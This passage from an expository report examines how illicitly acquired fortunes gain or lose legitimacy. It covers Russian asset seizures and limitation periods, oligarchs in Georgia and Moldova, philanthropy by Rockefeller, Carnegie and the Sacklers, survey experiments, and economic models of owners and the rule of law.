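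Most of the owners who lost companies had been loyal, or at least had not criticised the war. OSW argues that sanctions left Putin with less to distribute among his closest associates, so he began to take from people who mattered less to him. According to NV, Arnold Khachaturov, head of the research group Cedar, told The Wall Street Journal that more than 90 percent of confiscated assets go to state corporations or Putin's old friends. The war has also weakened one reason not to seize companies, because few foreign investors remain to be frightened away.

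The Journal's own explanation, that the Kremlin needs money for the war, fits the earlier figures less well. Privatisation, which included the resale of seized companies, raised about 130 billion roubles in 2024, less than 0.4 percent of federal budget revenue.

A few owners have escaped confiscation. Prosecutors tried to confiscate Andrey Melnichenko's energy company in 2023 but withdrew the claim after he donated an undisclosed sum to an unnamed charity. The owners of a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo won it back on appeal, even though the state defence corporation Rostec wanted it. OSW suspects that others in Putin's circle thought Rostec had grown too greedy. If so, the owners got their plant back because powerful people disagreed about who should have it.

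### Time limits that start when prosecutors choose

Russian prosecutors have found a way around the time limit that appeared to protect old privatisations. In 2005, during the destruction of Yukos, Putin proposed cutting the limitation period for challenging invalid deals from ten years to three, and parliament did so. Prosecutors later argued that the three years began only when they discovered a violation. In May 2025, according to OSW, the Constitutional Court accepted that the period starts with the prosecutors' inspection. Prosecutors could then bring a timely claim in 2025 over a factory privatised in 1994, if nobody had inspected the paperwork until 2024.

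The court had already ruled, in October 2024, that ordinary limitation periods do not apply to corruption claims. The case concerned a man who had held public office between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutors wanted the state to take his interests in 22 businesses, worth over 9 billion roubles. Under the ruling, prosecutors must still prove that the official profited from his position and trace the proceeds into later assets. The court also said that the ruling should not harm buyers who knew nothing of the corruption. The law firm Pepeliaev Group, in *Russia's Constitutional Court has resolved how limitation periods should be applied*, doubts that this will help buyers much, because they can hardly check every past owner of a company for corruption with no cut-off date.

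In June 2026 Putin signed a law that protects owners of privatised property by barring the state from suing more than ten years after a violation took place, as ПРАЙМ's *Путин подписал закон о десятилетнем сроке давности по искам о приватизации* (2026) reported. Within that limit, the state still has three years to sue after it learns of a violation. The limit also covers pending cases in which the court has not yet ruled. The law's drafters wanted to reassure people who had invested in their companies for years, even if the original privatisation had broken some rules. But the limit does not apply to claims under anti-corruption and anti-extremism legislation, according to АПН's *Истребование незаконно приватизированного имущества ограничено 10 годами, подписан закон об аресте имущества* (2026).

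The exception for corruption claims is large. By NSP's count, they accounted for about three-quarters of the value the state took in the first eight months of 2026. If the owner of the 1994 factory once sat in a regional legislature, prosecutors can ignore the privatisation and accuse him of misusing his office.

Three weeks after Putin signed the law, the Supreme Court confirmed that corruption claims have no time limit. But the court also said that defendants may use any evidence to show that their money was lawful, however long ago they received it, and that the state can't take what they acquired before entering public office, according to РАПСИ's *Cрок давности для обращения имущества в доход государства не ограничен* (2026). Igor Krasnov, the judge who chaired the session, had previously headed the service that brings these claims, as Prosecutor General.

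The 2026 law may still offer some protection to an owner who has never held office and whose company no one powerful wants. But parliament has now promised a firm time limit twice, and owners have seen the first promise broken.

### Owners who took power themselves

An owner who becomes the ruler no longer has to trust anyone else's promise of protection. Bidzina Ivanishvili did this in Georgia, and Vladimir Plahotniuc did it in Moldova.

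Ivanishvili made several billion dollars in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s. His bank, Rossiysky Kredit, was one of the three that complained about the rigging of the loans-for-shares auctions. No court has found that he made his money illegally, so the fortune is at most irregular. He returned to Georgia, founded the Georgian Dream party and defeated the governing party in 2012, when his wealth was about a third of the country's annual output. He served as prime minister for about a year. Critics say he has run the country from behind the scenes ever since, which he and his party deny.

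Political power gives Ivanishvili influence over tax law as well as protection from prosecutors. In 2024 parliament exempted assets brought to Georgia from offshore tax havens from several taxes. The government said this would attract capital, while opponents said it was meant to help Ivanishvili move his money out of reach of Western sanctions. The United States sanctioned him that December, accusing him of undermining Georgian democracy for Russia's benefit, an accusation his party rejects. He has also won in foreign courts, with judges in Singapore and Bermuda ordering Credit Suisse companies to pay him hundreds of millions of dollars after one of the bank's managers defrauded him.

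Plahotniuc dominated Moldova's government in the late 2010s as leader of the Democratic Party, though he never became prime minister. In February 2019 the party won only 30 of the 101 seats in parliament. That June his pro-Russian and pro-European opponents, who agreed on little else, formed a coalition against him, and he left the country. Greek police detained him in July 2025, and Greece extradited him two months later.

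In April 2026 a court in Chisinau sentenced Vladimir Plahotniuc to 19 years in prison for bank fraud, money laundering and taking part in a criminal organisation. The case concerned the theft of about $1 billion from three Moldovan banks in 2014. Prosecutors said that companies linked to him had received $39 million and €3.5 million of the money. He denies the allegations and calls the verdict political revenge, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). Appeal hearings began in October. The European Union's top court has upheld the annulment of the EU's original sanctions against him because officials had not checked whether Moldova respected his rights, but he remains under sanctions through a newer decision.

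The clearest difference between the two men is that Ivanishvili's party kept winning national elections, though the opposition and many foreign observers disputed the 2024 result. Plahotniuc depended on a divided parliament and lost power when his opponents united. The source of the money probably matters too. Moldovan taxpayers had to cover the losses of the looted banks, so any government that replaced Plahotniuc had both a crime to investigate and voters who wanted someone punished. Ivanishvili grew rich in another country before he entered politics. A hostile Georgian government, which he has not yet faced, would find it harder to attack the origins of his fortune and would probably have to focus on how he used power instead.

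## Good works: whether giving makes tainted wealth acceptable

An owner who cannot rely on a ruler can try to win over the public by giving some of the money away. The usual model is Andrew Carnegie, the steelmaker who gave away about $350 million before he died in 1919. *Creating a Culture of Giving*, a 2012 opinion article in The Moscow Times, urged Russia's moguls to follow this "ruthless capitalist" if they wanted the nation to accept the privatisations of the 1990s. The evidence suggests that giving helps, but more slowly and less completely than this advice implies.

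### Carnegie's argument

Carnegie explained his giving in "The Gospel of Wealth" (1889). He believed that competition inevitably concentrated money in a few able hands, and that everyone gained from the cheaper goods that resulted. He thought that leaving a fortune to children would probably spoil them, and that leaving it to charity in a will deserved little credit because the giver could not have taken it with him. In his view, a rich man should therefore live modestly, provide moderately for his family and treat the rest as money held in trust for the community, to be spent while he was alive. Carnegie wrote that a man who died rich "dies disgraced", and he favoured heavy taxes on large estates.

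He disliked almsgiving and preferred to fund libraries, universities and parks, which helped people who were trying to help themselves. He also thought a large sum spent on such things did workers more good than the same sum handed out to them in small amounts over many years.

This last claim is the weak point if the fortune is tainted. A trustee looks after money that belongs to other people, and Carnegie assumed those people were the community in general. If some of the money came from underpaying workers or cheating investors, it is owed to those workers or investors, and a library doesn't repay them. In 1892 Carnegie's company broke the union at its Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania, after a battle between strikers and hired guards that killed at least ten people. Carnegie opened a library there six years later.

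### The tainted money dispute of 1905

In 1905 John D. Rockefeller gave $100,000 to the Congregational churches' overseas mission board. Washington Gladden, a well-known Ohio pastor who had recently become the churches' national moderator, demanded that the board return it. A historian of religion tells the story in The Conversation.

Gladden accepted that Rockefeller had kept "within the letter of the law", so his objection was to what this report calls an irregular fortune. He argued that recipients were still morally responsible for taking the money. In his view, Standard Oil had been brutal and unscrupulous, and no gift could make up for "the lowering of ideals and the blurring of consciences" required to accept it. He believed that institutions that took tainted money would become tainted themselves.

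The board's defenders gave several answers. A subcommittee held that the board was not responsible for anything that happened before it received a gift. Graham Taylor, a Chicago minister and social reformer, thought a gift could be separated from the person who had made the money. *The Outlook*, a religious newspaper, warned that rich people would stop giving if churches investigated their lives. An anonymous letter writer said it was better for missionaries to have the money than for Rockefeller to keep it.

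The letter writer had the best argument, because returning the money would have helped Rockefeller but none of the people Standard Oil had harmed. But that argument justifies only taking the money, not thanking or honouring the donor. *The Outlook* asked churches to judge rich men gently so that the gifts would continue, which partly supports Gladden. The board could have taken the cheque and gone on criticising Standard Oil, although a donor who wanted approval might not have sent another.

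Only 25 of the board's 189 members sided with Gladden, and the board kept the money. It later tacitly agreed not to take gifts from anyone so controversial. A recipient can also pass tainted money on. Harvard promised to give what remained of its donations from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, to groups that support victims of sexual assault.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and Ludlow

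Rockefeller's plan for a foundation involved far more money and met more resistance. When his representatives asked Congress to charter it in 1910, he had already set aside about $50 million in Standard Oil shares, and the government's antitrust suit against the company was on its way to the Supreme Court. President William Howard Taft opposed the bill. Theodore Roosevelt said that no amount of charity in spending such a fortune could make up for misconduct in acquiring it.

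Rockefeller's side offered to cap the foundation's size at $100 million, let Congress dissolve it, and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto new trustees. The House passed the amended bill in 1913, but the Senate did not. New York State then granted a charter with none of these conditions, so Congress's suspicion delayed the foundation by three years and left it with more freedom than Rockefeller had asked for.

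Within a year, the foundation was caught up in the Colorado coal strike that led to the Ludlow killings. The miners had walked out in September 1913, and strikers evicted by the Rockefellers' Colorado Fuel and Iron and other companies moved into tents. The tents caught fire during an attack on the camp on 20 April 1914. About twenty people died that day, including two women and eleven children who suffocated in a pit where they had taken shelter.

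The foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. King also advised John D. Rockefeller Jr. on how to handle the miners, which made the foundation look like an arm of the family business. In 1915 the Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had set up to investigate labour unrest, questioned both Rockefeller and his father at length.

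A Religion News Service column quotes two of the foundation's main critics. John Lawson, a leader of the strike, accused the Rockefellers of trying to "substitute philanthropy for justice". He called the money that foundations were spending so generously "the withheld wages of the American working class". Frank Walsh, the lawyer who chaired the commission, was more worried about the recipients. He said that thousands of scientists, social workers and economists already received Rockefeller subsidies and would become less willing to attack economic abuses.

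The foundation could address Walsh's objection. It came to rely on professional staff and made grants to organisations it did not control. Raymond Fosdick, an adviser to the family, wrote that nothing else could free the research from suspicion. These changes did not answer Lawson, because the miners still had no claim on the money. Rockefeller Jr. visited Colorado in September 1915 and introduced a plan that gave workers elected representatives and better conditions, but the company still refused to recognise their union.

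### How far the gifts changed opinion

The evidence of how Americans saw Rockefeller in 1905 comes from newspapers and politicians, because nobody polled the public about him. In 1913 the Senate refused to charter his charity. By the time he died in 1937, most newspapers were writing about him chiefly as a philanthropist, and when Congress examined his grandson Nelson's nomination for vice president in 1974, it treated Standard Oil's methods as a thing of the past. If giving changed his reputation, the change took about a generation and more than $500 million in gifts.

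The gifts probably did much to make the Rockefeller fortune acceptable. Rockefeller money paid for a campaign against hookworm in the American South and for the research that produced a yellow fever vaccine. Many people who had no reason to like Standard Oil could see the results.

But other things changed too. Rockefeller had stopped running the company in the 1890s, and its break-up in 1911 removed the main grievance against him. After Ludlow, the family employed Ivy Lee, a pioneer of public relations. Rockefeller also lived to 97, outliving most of the people he had ruined. Jay Gould left nothing to charity and had a much worse reputation, but his heirs' legal title to his fortune was just as sound. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that giving made Rockefeller better liked and wasn't what kept his fortune secure.

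### An experiment with 660 Russian businesspeople

Historians cannot observe how people would have regarded Rockefeller without his gifts, but a survey can describe owners who differ only in what they did with their wealth. In *Original Sin, Good Works, and Property Rights in Russia*, Frye (2006) used this method with 660 Russian businesspeople to study whether an owner could later make up for an illegal privatisation, the "original sin" of the title.

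Frye asked each respondent to consider an industrial enterprise that had passed into private hands. He varied at random whether the owner had run it well or badly, and whether the owner had provided public goods for the region. He then asked each respondent whether a court should review the privatisation if it had involved major violations of the law, and whether it should do so if the violations had been minor. Frye's 2005 working paper gives investing in the enterprise as an example of running it well. It dates the survey to February 2005, when the state was dismantling Yukos.

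The economist Rostislav Kapelyushnikov reproduces the results in *Собственность без легитимности?* ("Ownership Without Legitimacy?", 2008). The table shows the share who answered "yes" or "probably yes" to a court review.

| What the owner did later | Major violations | Minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the firm well and provided public goods | 48.0% | 22.8% |
| Ran the firm badly but provided public goods | 61.5% | 33.5% |
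| Ran the firm well but provided no public goods | 69.0% | 33.1% |
| Ran the firm badly and provided no public goods | 71.8% | 36.2% |

Averaged over the other conditions, major violations raised support for a court review of ownership by about 31 percentage points. Providing public goods lowered it by 11 points, and running the firm well lowered it by 7.5. When an owner had committed major violations but had run the firm well and helped the region, 48 percent of respondents still wanted a review. Only 36 percent wanted one when the owner had done neither but had committed only minor violations.

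Good works still helped the worst offenders a lot. The share of respondents against such an owner fell from 71.8 percent to 48 percent if he had both managed his company well and benefited the region. Good management alone made a difference of only about 3 points. If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 165 people, and a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. The small effect of good management weakens the argument that Russia's oligarchs earned their companies by improving them. Respondents seem to have given credit for good management mainly when the region benefited too.

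Frye concluded that original sin is hard to expunge but that good works make property more legitimate. He did not randomise the violations, so their effect is less certain than it looks. The managers answered about both major and minor violations, and some may have exaggerated the contrast to seem consistent. In October 2006 Frye repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the Russian public and randomised the violations as well. Their severity had a statistically significant effect only when the owner had provided no public goods. The public was harsher than the managers about privatised property in general, but may have been more willing to let generosity offset a serious violation.

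Kapelyushnikov, who used only the managers' results, called hopes of legitimising property through corporate giving largely illusory. He cited a similar survey from Benin by the political scientists Raymond Duch and Harvey Palmer, who in 2000 asked 1,513 people about a man whose land the government wanted to take. The man had either bought the plot legally or squatted on it, and had either improved it or left it idle. Forty-nine percent thought the state owed a squatter who had improved the land at least its full value, compared with 78 percent for a legal buyer who had left it idle.

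The Benin survey confirms that people care more about how someone got property than about how well he used it. It is much weaker evidence about giving, because the public good in the survey was a water tower that the government planned to build on the land. The survey therefore tested when people would let the state take property, not whether an owner's generosity made the property his.

### Why Russian owners give

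Frye also asked the businesspeople about their own firms, and those who provided public goods for their region were more likely to invest in their companies. He suggests a political reason: public goods make ownership feel safer, so investment becomes more attractive. That fits the experiment, but a firm with plenty of cash can afford both a new clinic and a new production line, so the link may have nothing to do with legitimacy.

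Many gifts are also less voluntary than they look. Frye cites a 2006 survey in which 210 Russian business leaders, officials and researchers often named pressure from the authorities as a reason for firms' social programmes. The sample was not representative, but Andrey Melnichenko's case fits the pattern. After he donated to an unnamed charity, prosecutors dropped their claim to his energy company. Such a gift is closer to a fee for political protection than to Carnegie's libraries, and the public may never hear of it.

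Public generosity also failed to save Yukos, which ran a conspicuous campaign to improve its image before the state broke it up. Frye thinks its owners may have been too unpopular for good works to help. Even popular owners might not have been able to save the company, since the Kremlin made the decision.

### What people in 28 countries wanted

In 2006 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank surveyed 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries. They asked what should happen to "most privatized companies" and offered four answers. Kapelyushnikov gives the figures by country.

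| Answer | All 28 countries | Russia | Estonia | Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them with their owners, with no change | 19.4% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 15.3% |
| Leave them with their owners if they pay what the assets are worth | 34.8% | 31.5% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Renationalise them, then privatise them again more transparently | 16.7% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Renationalise them and keep them in state hands | 29.0% | 36.7% | 22.4% | 51.6% |

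*Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007) reports that more than 80 percent of respondents wanted some kind of change, including a majority in every country. Only 29 percent wanted the state to keep the companies, while about 71 percent, and 63 percent in Russia, chose an option in which the companies would end up with private owners. Most people accepted private ownership but objected to how these particular owners had acquired the companies.

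A later paper by the same four researchers, *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2011), reports that people whose skills suited a planned economy wanted privatisation revised mainly because they preferred state property. People who had suffered long hardship in the 1990s also doubted that privatisation had been legitimate. An oligarch's gifts might ease doubts about legitimacy, but they are unlikely to win over someone who thinks no private person should own a steelworks.

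Kapelyushnikov reports that even people who had done well out of the new economy shared the doubts. In a 2007 poll of Russian company owners and top managers, 73 percent wanted to revise at least some privatisations. He infers that ideology and self-interest can't explain such wide agreement, and that Russians were mostly reacting to having seen people win by cheating. In 2016, Grigoryev and Kurdin's *Unresolved issue of private property legitimacy in Russia* found that most Russians still disapproved of the privatisations, although living standards had risen and a new generation had grown up.

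### Whether a payment could settle the matter

The most popular answer in the survey was to let owners keep their companies if they paid what the assets were worth. It appeals to people who want private firms and to people who think the state was cheated. Suppose a businessman paid $100 million in a rigged auction for a company worth $300 million. If he pays the missing $200 million, he keeps the company and the state recovers its loss without having to run it.

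The researchers interpreted this answer differently over time. In 2007 and 2011, they took it as a sign of concern about how owners had acquired their companies. *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2009) counted it as support for the status quo, because some respondents might simply have wanted the rich to pay more tax. By that count, only 46.7 percent wanted to revise privatisation. The question also didn't specify whether owners should pay what the assets had been worth at the time of the sale or what they were worth now. For the owners of Yukos, the difference would have been billions of dollars.

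Britain had tried a payment of this kind in 1997, when a new Labour government imposed a one-off tax on utilities that its predecessors had privatised too cheaply. The government valued each company at nine times its average annual profit in the first four years after privatisation, subtracted the sale price, and took 23 percent of the difference. A company that sold for £1 billion and then made £200 million a year would be valued at £1.8 billion and owe £184 million. The tax raised about £5 billion, and the dispute over the sale prices faded.

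Mikhail Khodorkovsky proposed a compensation tax for Russia, and a bill reached parliament but did not become law. Kapelyushnikov doubts the tax would have worked. He argues that Britain's tax on privatised companies corrected an honest mistake, because nobody had known what the companies were worth. He asks whether the British public would have settled for a tax if it had learned that the buyers had fixed the price with the organisers and had their rivals excluded on a pretext. He expected such measures to reduce the share of Russians who rejected privatisation from 80 or 90 percent to 60 or 70 percent at best.

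The survey is somewhat more encouraging. In Russia, 18.5 percent of respondents would have left the companies alone, and another 31.5 percent would have done so if the owners paid, which adds up to half. But the second group had in mind a payment equal to the full worth of the assets, and owners would have lobbied for something closer to the British 23 percent. People may also accept a payment in a survey but reject the actual deal when they learn the price.

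The commitment problem that undermines political protection applies here too. Konstantin Sonin, an economist whom Kapelyushnikov quotes, pointed out that if parliament forgave the privatisations for $3 billion, nothing could stop it from demanding more the next year. Each payment would leave the owners weaker and more willing to pay again.

A tax is a better way of making amends than philanthropy in one respect, because the state decides how much the owner must pay and who benefits. A philanthropist makes both decisions himself and often has a building named after him. A tax therefore comes closer to the justice Lawson wanted, though a Russian tax would have gone into the general budget rather than to the people the auctions had harmed.

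### Experiments on suspect motives and dirty money

*Tainted Altruism* (2014), by the psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain, studied how people judge good deeds that also benefit the person who does them. People judged a man more harshly for volunteering at a homeless shelter to impress a woman who worked there than for taking a job in a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the volunteering helped anyone. The effect weakened when the researchers reminded people that he could have chosen to help no one. A magnate who visibly gives to repair his name may face the same reaction, and his best defence is the one the anonymous letter writer gave in 1905.

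In several experiments reported in *Dirty Money* (2017), Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman found that people said they were less keen to have stolen cash, even though it would buy just as much. Participants were willing to give such cash to charity, as if a good use could counteract its history. This helps to explain why a donation feels like a remedy. But participants were imagining small sums and had not stolen anything themselves, so the results show less about how the public judges a thief who gives away part of what he took.

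### The Sacklers

The Sackler family's case shows that donors can lose the standing their gifts brought them. For decades the family was among the leading patrons of museums and universities in the United States and Britain, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York named a wing after them. Two branches of the family owned Purdue Pharma, which introduced the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes over how it had marketed opioids, and in 2020 Purdue did the same. No member of the family has faced criminal charges, and the owners deny wrongdoing.

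Few museum visitors connected the Sackler name with OxyContin until magazine articles in 2017 set out the history. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to the drug, then began organising protests inside the museums. By 2019 the Guggenheim, the Tate and Britain's National Portrait Gallery had all said they would take no more Sackler money, as The Conversation noted. The Louvre removed the name that year, the Metropolitan Museum in 2021, and the Tate, the British Museum and several others in 2022. The museums generally kept the earlier gifts.

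The public already knew what Standard Oil was accused of when Rockefeller made his gifts, so people who came to admire him did so in spite of it. The Sacklers' standing, by contrast, depended largely on the public not knowing where their money came from, and it collapsed when the public found out. Their critics also had a stronger grievance, because opioid deaths were still rising. The museum wings that had advertised the family's generosity gave bereaved relatives and other campaigners an obvious place to protest.

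The OxyContin scandal also damaged the reputation of Arthur Sackler, a relative who had nothing to do with the drug. He died in 1987, and his heirs sold their share of the business before OxyContin existed. Campaigners still wanted Harvard to take his name off one of its museums, partly because he had pioneered aggressive drug advertising, but Harvard refused in 2024.

The family lost property because of lawsuits against Purdue, not because museums broke with them. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement because it would have shielded the Sacklers from claims by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan, under which family members give up Purdue and pay $6.5–7 billion over fifteen years. Most of the money goes to state and local governments for dealing with the opioid crisis, and a smaller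 part goes to individual victims. People who do not accept the settlement can still sue the family. The plan also bars family members from having institutions named after them in return for donations.

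## Whether people who took wealth illicitly come to want the rule of law

Gifts and political protection leave an owner dependent on other people's goodwill. Independent courts would protect him better, because they would stop a ruler from taking his company at will. Several architects of Russia's privatisation expected the new owners to demand such courts for this reason, even if they had acquired their companies through theft.

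### The optimistic claim

Anatoly Chubais, who ran Russia's privatisation programme, reportedly complained that the country's businessmen were "stealing absolutely everything", but he was willing to let them because he thought they would then become "owners and decent administrators". Freeland attributed the remark to him, and Hoff and Stiglitz (2005) repeat it in *The Creation of the Rule of Law*. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who had advised on the programme, wrote in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that privatisation would create a powerful lobby for institutional reform.

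The reasoning was sensible. A manager who sells a state factory's machinery and keeps the money loses nothing, but once he owns the factory, he is selling his own property. People asked at the time why anyone would steal Gazprom when he could make billions from running it. An owner also wants banks to lend to him and customers to pay him, and reliable courts make both easier.

Specialists on Russia were doubtful because the country had no independent judges and little experience of markets, and networks of illegal trade had survived from Soviet times. According to Hoff and Stiglitz's *The Transition from Communism* (2004), many Western economists replied that there was no "Soviet man", only "economic man", who would respond to incentives like anyone else. Advocates of fast privatisation also thought that waiting for better laws was hopeless, because nobody would lobby for them until there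 were owners.

### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson had already described how a thief might come to favour order. His example was from China in the 1920s, where the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army he defeated.

A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls a territory and can take from it every year, so he does better by taking only a share and keeping other thieves out. If he collects a third of all income, he gains from spending $1 on a road that raises income by more than $3. Olson thought most governments began as stationary bandits.

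The bandit's restraint lasts only while he expects to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays him $15 million a year in tax. He would collect $150 million over ten years but only $45 million over three, so he will seize the factory if he expects to rule for only three more years. He cannot credibly promise restraint because no judge can overrule him, and a stationary bandit therefore provides order without the rule of law.

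Olson thought that courts able to bind a ruler came from stalemate. After England's civil wars, no faction could defeat the rest or control a territory of its own. In 1689 the factions settled for a Parliament that included them all, and for independent judges to protect them from one another. This account gives the most support to the claim that people who took wealth illicitly come to want the rule of law, because several equally matched oligarchs might strike the same bargain. But Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) note that rulers and their friends usually exempt themselves from the rules. When they do, their ownership of companies doesn't protect anyone else.

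### Build or strip

Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz made a mathematical model of the optimistic claim that people who took wealth illicitly come to want the rule of law. Their assumptions favour the claim, since no owner is powerful enough to buy special treatment and the owners can obtain the rule of law by supporting it. Hoff and Stiglitz define the rule of law as secure property rights open to everyone, with predictable rules for settling disputes.

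Each owner either builds value by investing in his company or strips its assets and moves the money somewhere safe. His choice depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | Probability that the rule of law arrives |
| *V*<sub>L</sub> | What building is worth to him if it arrives |
| *V*<sub>N</sub> | What building is worth to him if it does not |
| *θ* | What he can get by stripping |
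| *λ* | Share of his stripping gains that he loses if the law arrives |
| *x* | Share of owners who do not support the law |

He builds if he can expect more from building, *πV*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *π*)*V*<sub>N</sub>, than from stripping, *θ*(1 − *λπ*).

Suppose building is worth $100 million under the rule of law and $25 million without it. The owner can instead strip $50 million and keep all of it whether or not the law arrives, so *λ* is zero. He does better on average by building if the law has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving. If he thinks the chance is 50 percent, building is worth $62.5 million on average and he builds, but if he thinks it is 20 percent, building is worth $40 million and he strips.

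Owners who build up their assets want the rule of law, but those who strip them have already taken their money and have no use for it. The more owners strip, the less likely the rule of law is to be established. Hoff and Stiglitz illustrate this with an example in *After the Big Bang?*. Converted into dollars, the amounts that different owners could gain by stripping are spread evenly from zero to $100 million. The probability that the rule of law is established is the square of the share of owners who support it.

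| Owners who do not support the law | Chance of law | Expected value of building | Owners who would gain more by stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $100 million | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | $86 million | 14% |
| 30% | 49% | $62 million | 38% |
| 50% | 25% | $44 million | 56% |
| 67% | 11% | $33 million | 67% |
| 80% | 4% | $28 million | 72% |

If every owner supports the rule of law, it is established and nobody strips assets. But if a tenth of the owners stop supporting it, its chances fall enough that 14 percent would gain more by stripping, which lowers the chances further. This continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of establishing the rule of law is one in nine. The average owner can then expect about $56 million, although each could have had $100 million under the rule of law. No single owner can stop this, because his own support barely changes the odds.

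### Stealing now and wanting law later

Chubais seems to have hoped that owners would steal first and support the law afterwards. Hoff and Stiglitz allow for this in a version of the model where owners look ahead over many periods. An owner who is stripping opposes the law for now if *λθ* is greater than *z*(*V*<sub>L</sub> − *S*<sub>N</sub>). *λθ* is what he would lose this period under the law. *V*<sub>L</sub> and *S*<sub>N</sub> are now what each unit of assets will earn over a lifetime, under the law and under continued stripping. *z* is the share of his assets that survives a period of stripping, discounted because he values future income less than present income.

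Suppose an owner can strip $10 million from his company this year and the law would take back 30 percent of it, or $3 million. He supports the law if it would also add $5 million to the value of what is left of the company, but opposes it if he has already run the company down so far that the law would add only $2 million. Stripping therefore weakens his reason to want the law later.

In Hoff and Stiglitz's numerical example, owners can all support the rule of law and get it in the first period. But the economy can also settle into a state where 87 percent of owners strip assets and 75 percent oppose the law, which then takes 16 periods to arrive on average. The 12 percent who strip assets but still support the law are the kind of owners Chubais hoped for, but there are too few of them. Owners as a group earn 4.5 units over their lifetimes in this state, compared with 5.5 if the law had come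 at once.

This result depends on *λ*. If the law let owners keep everything they had stripped, *λ* would be zero and they would all support it. An amnesty aims for this, but Hoff and Stiglitz doubt that any government can fully protect stolen assets. A later parliament can repeal the amnesty. Judges and jurors are less willing to enforce rules they consider unjust. Even a careful legal definition of property leaves some disputes open.

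A higher *λ* also has an advantage, because it makes stripping less attractive in the first place. If the law would take back 30 percent of the $50 million in the earlier illustration, that owner would build whenever he thought the chance of law was above 28 percent, instead of 33 percent. Tough treatment of strippers deters some owners from stripping, but it turns those who have already stripped against reform.

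The expected timing of the rule of law also matters. Hoff and Stiglitz think the worst case may be an owner who expects the law to arrive in a few years and to challenge his title to the company. He has a strong incentive to strip the company's assets quickly and send the money abroad. They compare this to a Russian town in 1920 where residents cut down the street trees over a weekend, between the White Army's departure and the Red Army's arrival.

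### Why the richest may prefer weak courts

Hoff and Stiglitz describe owners who fail to get a law that would benefit them all. *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin 2002) offers a bleaker explanation, in which the richest owners are better off without such a law. Where the state protects property badly, owners pay for guards, lawyers and friendly officials. A rich owner gets more out of this spending, because one helpful minister can protect a dozen of his companies and also help him take companies from other people.

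In Sonin's model, an owner with productive capital *k* who spends *h* on protection ends up with *k* × *h*<sup>*q*</sup> × *g*, where *q* is the weakness of public protection and *g* keeps the total capital in the economy the same. Private protection therefore only moves capital from one owner to another. When *q* is zero, the state protects everyone fully and private protection is pointless.

In a made-up example, let *q* be 0.1. One magnate has $100 million of capital, 10,000 small owners have $1 million each, and everyone spends an amount equal to a tenth of their capital on protection. The magnate ends up with about $158 million, a gain of $58 million for $10 million of spending. Each small owner loses less than $6,000 to him but has spent $100,000 on protection.

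Sonin shows that owners below a certain level of wealth want full public protection of property, while those above it prefer somewhat weaker protection. If the rich have enough extra political influence, the country can stay poor and badly governed indefinitely. He acknowledges that this is limited by the rich still having to defend themselves against one another.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If Hoff and Stiglitz are right, a government could do a lot just by convincing owners that the rule of law will be established. If Sonin is right, the richest owners would resist harder once they believed it, and someone would have to overrule them.

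### How well this fits Russia

Russia in the 1990s looks much like both models. Between 1995 and 2001, $15–20 billion a year left the country, about 5 percent of its annual output. Company managers fought attempts to strengthen the securities regulator. In a 1999 survey that Hoff and Stiglitz cite, 73 percent of Russian firms had no confidence that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights, compared with 25 percent in Poland.

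The richest owners called for law when it suited them. In 1997 Vladimir Potanin's group fought a rival for a stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest. Both sides used newspapers, television programmes and senior officials against each other, and Potanin's side announced it was fighting for the rule of law. Stiglitz remarked that oligarchs wanted the law only once their influence in the Kremlin was fading.

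Hoff and Stiglitz also expected less demand for law in countries rich in oil and minerals, which owners can easily strip and sell abroad. Among the 14 post-communist countries they compared, 40 percent of firms distrusted the legal system where fuel and minerals made up less than 10 percent of exports, compared with 68 percent where they made up more than 20 percent. But only three countries were above 20 percent, and weak law may have caused part of the pattern by holding back manufacturing.

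Poland privatised its large companies more slowly than Russia and did better on both growth and the rule of law. Hoff and Stiglitz take this as strong evidence against Russia's approach, but it is weaker than they suggest because Poland also had an influential church, a famous trade union and the prospect of joining the European Union.

Their model fits Russia less well after about 1999. Yukos, which had been cutting investment, began to invest heavily. In an essay for general readers, Sonin noted that the former oligarch groups were making their ownership more transparent, partly because they needed foreign finance. He took this as a sign that they were becoming more willing to respect other people's property. Chubais's prediction had partly come true, though late.

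One likely reason is that by then the owners had squeezed out many of the other shareholders. Stripping a company's assets is most profitable when someone else owns part of it. Hoff and Stiglitz themselves observe that a person who controlled all of a company's assets would simply want nobody to steal from him.

Neither model includes a ruler who can refuse what the owners want, a gap that the destruction of Yukos then exposed. In Hoff and Stiglitz's model, the owners' preferences determine whether the rule of law is established, and Sonin assumes that private protection works for the rich. Mikhail Khodorkovsky lost his company despite having lawyers, money and allies in parliament.

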